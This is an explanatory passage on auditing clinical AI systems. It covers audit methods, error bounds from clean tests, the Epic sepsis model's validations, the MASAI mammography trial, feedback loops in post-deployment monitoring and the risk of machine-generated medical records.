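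A choice between treatments is the hardest decision to check, because nobody sees what the rejected treatment would have done. A randomised trial can compare the average results of two treatments, but it cannot show which would have been better for the teacher with cancer of the oesophagus. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes models that forecast what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, and a trial could check such forecasts for groups. Ordinary risk models don't forecast the effect of choosing a treatment. According to *Making predictions under interventions*, some doctors try to estimate it by entering the values they expect a patient to have after treatment and reading the new risk, but this method is unreliable.

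For many decisions, a hospital can check the system's record but not the individual conclusion. How far the hospital can rely on that record depends on how well someone has audited the system.

### How an audit proceeds

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method of auditing software for use in medicine. Its main example is a system for detecting hip fractures on X-rays.

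The auditors first define the system's purpose. The hip system looks for breaks near the top of the thigh bone, and a positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team and further scans if necessary. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen.

Next, the auditors list the ways the system could fail and rank them. In the hip audit, they scored each failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could cause injury or death. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. Liu and colleagues use the combined score only to decide what to investigate first, and they warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

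The auditors then collect documents and data and start testing, preferably on patients from the hospital that will use the system. They check each error for anything the patients have in common. The hip system was wrong on 2.5 per cent of X-rays overall, but several of its errors involved bones deformed by conditions such as Paget's disease. When the auditors labelled all the X-rays with abnormal bones or joints, they found that the system was wrong on half of them. They did not need to know how the network recognised a fracture to find this. The audit also found that the system detected a smaller share of fractures at the threshold its developers had chosen in advance, according to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022).

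Auditors can also choose subgroups before they see any errors. Liu and colleagues describe a pneumothorax classifier that scored 0.87 overall on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, but 0.94 for patients with chest drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients with drains already have a diagnosis, so the classifier did worse on those who still needed one. Hospitals do not usually record in their X-ray databases whether a drain is visible, so somebody had to suspect the problem and label the films.

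Once auditors know where a system fails, its developers can retrain it or change its threshold. A hospital usually can't retrain the system, but it can ask for a second human reading, stop using the system on some patients, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hip system might have to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirms the problem. They also worry that such exclusions could lead to a two-tier service, in which some groups get worse care.

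### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the auditors are looking for one dangerous kind of error, such as missing an obvious fracture, and find none in n cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1 per cent. With none in 30 cases, it is 9.5 per cent, or 10 per cent by the approximation.

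If 30 of the 3,000 patients in the audit have a rare bone disease, and the system misses obvious fractures in 5 per cent of such patients, there is still a 21 per cent chance that it makes no errors on these 30. To lower the upper bound on the error rate for this group to 0.1 per cent, the auditors would need 3,000 patients with the disease. If only one patient in 100 has it, they would have to collect about 300,000 ordinary cases or search for these patients specifically.

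A failure can also be rare in the whole population. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing among 3,000 test cases. If a health service used the system on a million X-rays a year, the error would occur about 500 times. The calculation holds only if future patients and equipment resemble those in the test.

The more subgroups auditors test, the more likely it is that at least one will look worse by accident. If they test 20 unrelated subgroups and allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a bad subgroup result as something to confirm with more patients.

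### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where guessing scores 0.5. Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed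 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

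A later study suggests why the model's results could look better than they were. Researchers examined its scores for 77,000 patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's performance was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. A doctor can easily understand this shortcut, but it makes the alert useless to her because she already suspects sepsis.

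Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems.

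| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site. It also scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it probably depends much less on their suspicion.

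The sepsis model still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases had no usable prediction because the patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

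Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025. Independent researchers had published the model's poor results four years earlier. An audit protects patients only if someone responsible for the system acts on the findings. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

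### Silent running and the mammography trial

A hospital can test a system under real conditions by running it silently. The system makes predictions during normal care without showing them to staff, and auditors later compare them with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts, so the new version gave alerts while the old one ran silently.

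This may have made the new version look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had taken cultures and given antibiotics, among other conditions, and an alert could have prompted a doctor to do both. The alert would then have contributed to the diagnosis used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. A silent test would have removed the doubt, but a trial is needed to show whether doctors respond well to the alerts and whether patients benefit.

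The best example is Sweden's MASAI trial. It is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

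*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the main results. It focuses on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening or within two years of the last round. These cancers are a good check on the system because doctors find them without its help.

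| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse than standard reading on interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Earlier reports from the trial found that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI and that 29 per cent more cancers were detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

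The increase in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 75 more of these in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous before one of the next two screening rounds. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping her. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, 75 compared with 89, which suggests a real benefit.

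The trial was a successful audit without explanation, since comparing the two groups did not require knowing why the software gave a mammogram its score. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show how the software would perform alone.

### Monitoring after deployment

According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Patients, treatments and ways of recording data change, and each change can cause a distribution shift, so a hospital has to keep measuring the model's performance. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, or hard stop, below which the hospital immediately stops using the system.

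If an outcome takes a long time to observe, the hospital may notice a problem late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital could track how well the model predicts survival for five days.

An audit can also underestimate a model's accuracy when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80 per cent. The doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of those 80 emergencies. The records now show that 40 patients deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 20. Its sensitivity appears to have fallen to 50 per cent, and the share of its flags that were correct appears to have fallen from 80 to 20 per cent.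 A hospital that withdraws any model with a measured sensitivity below 60 per cent would withdraw this one, even though its predictions had helped doctors prevent 60 emergencies.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* by simulating extra treatment in the data of an existing model. The hospital could avoid the effect by hiding the predictions for some randomly chosen patients, but those patients might then miss treatment they need. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and correcting the figures accordingly. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones.

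The correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether that estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It also works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital visit, so it would not suit a sepsis model that updates its score every few minutes. Doctors' responses to a model's warnings can make it look worse or better. Preventing the predicted illness makes a correct warning look false, but a sepsis alert may make the model look more accurate by prompting the antibiotics that count towards the diagnosis.

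### When machines make the records

The sepsis study is a mild case of a problem that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau foresaw in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They expect malpractice law to push hospitals to use machines once the machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis. Demand for human diagnosticians would fall, fewer people would train, and hospitals may end up with what the paper calls a "diagnostic monoculture", in which they all rely on machines to diagnose a given type of disease. Most new diagnoses in medical records would then come from machines, and auditors use those records to check the machines, while developers use them to train new ones.

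Suppose a system always mistakes a rare lung infection for asthma. Doctors prescribe inhalers, and the patients' records list asthma. An auditor who compares the system's diagnoses with the records finds perfect agreement. If the patients get worse, the records may list severe asthma. Froomkin and colleagues ask where the data suggesting a different diagnosis would come from. They think the danger is greater if a second system chooses treatments based on the first one's diagnoses, because patients with the same symptoms would all get the same treatment, and nobody would see how they did on a different one.

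This problem is more serious when no outside evidence can show that the system was wrong. A biopsy, an interval cancer or a death can provide that evidence. The worry is strongest for sepsis and many psychiatric conditions, because no single test settles the diagnosis.

Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies, including a control group without AI, competing systems, and a tax on machine diagnosis to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. They favour changing malpractice law so that good care requires a physician to participate meaningfully. They admit this would be expensive, since the hospital would pay for both the machine and the doctor. It could also harm individual patients if the doctor overrules a machine that is right more often than she is.

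A hospital could more cheaply ask radiologists to read a random sample of films without seeing the system's output. This would help, but a small sample would leave the system's miss rate uncertain. If the hospital sampled 1 per cent of 100,000 films a year and 2 per cent of patients had a pneumothorax, the sample would contain about 20 cases. Even if the system caught all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 14 per cent. The hospital would also need radiologists who still read enough films to be good at it.

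### What auditors gain from looking inside

Liu and colleagues say auditors can get most of the benefit of access to a model's code and weights by running new cases through it and examining the outputs. Auditors can also alter a case and see how the output changes, as the engineer did with the mark in the corner. But there are practically unlimited ways to alter a case or divide patients into subgroups, so auditors need some idea of where to look.

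The first Epic model, for example, was a form of logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics. Anyone with the list of inputs and weights could have asked whether the model was only repeating what doctors already suspected. But the model was proprietary, and as late as 2024 the Michigan researchers could say only that they suspected it was. Commercial secrecy was a bigger obstacle here than any lack of a common basis.

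However, the list of inputs would not have settled the matter. The researchers needed patient data to discover that the score fell from 0.87 to 0.53. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the second version's inputs also include medicines that patients have received, though these may not include antibiotics. An auditor reading that list might reasonably have had the same suspicion, but the second version, which is also the harder of the two to read, performed well even before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

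Grote considers whether developers could make a model work in new hospitals without looking inside it. They might train it on larger and more varied data, or remove every misleading cue from the data. He doubts either would be enough, because privacy rules keep medical data sets small and there are too many possible cues to remove them all.

Reading a model can also reveal rare failures that a test may miss. Suppose a program calculates doses from body weight and contains a rule that treats a missing weight as 70 kilograms. If one record in 10,000 has no weight, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of 3,000 test cases will trigger the rule. A pharmacist who reads the rule will see that a small child could get an adult's dose. A neural network has no such written rule to read. Researchers can look for internal features that respond to a suspected cue, as they did with tissue folds, but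 failing to find one does not prove that the network ignores the cue.

Finally, Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process, because the same process is likely to cause mistakes later. Outcome data alone cannot identify such errors, because the statistician records a correct flag as a success even when the mark in the corner led to it.

But an unfamiliar cue can be valid. An auditor who rejected every cue she did not recognise would have rejected the network that predicted knee pain. She would have to test a cue on patients from other hospitals, with other equipment, to find out whether it reflects disease or an accidental pattern in the records.
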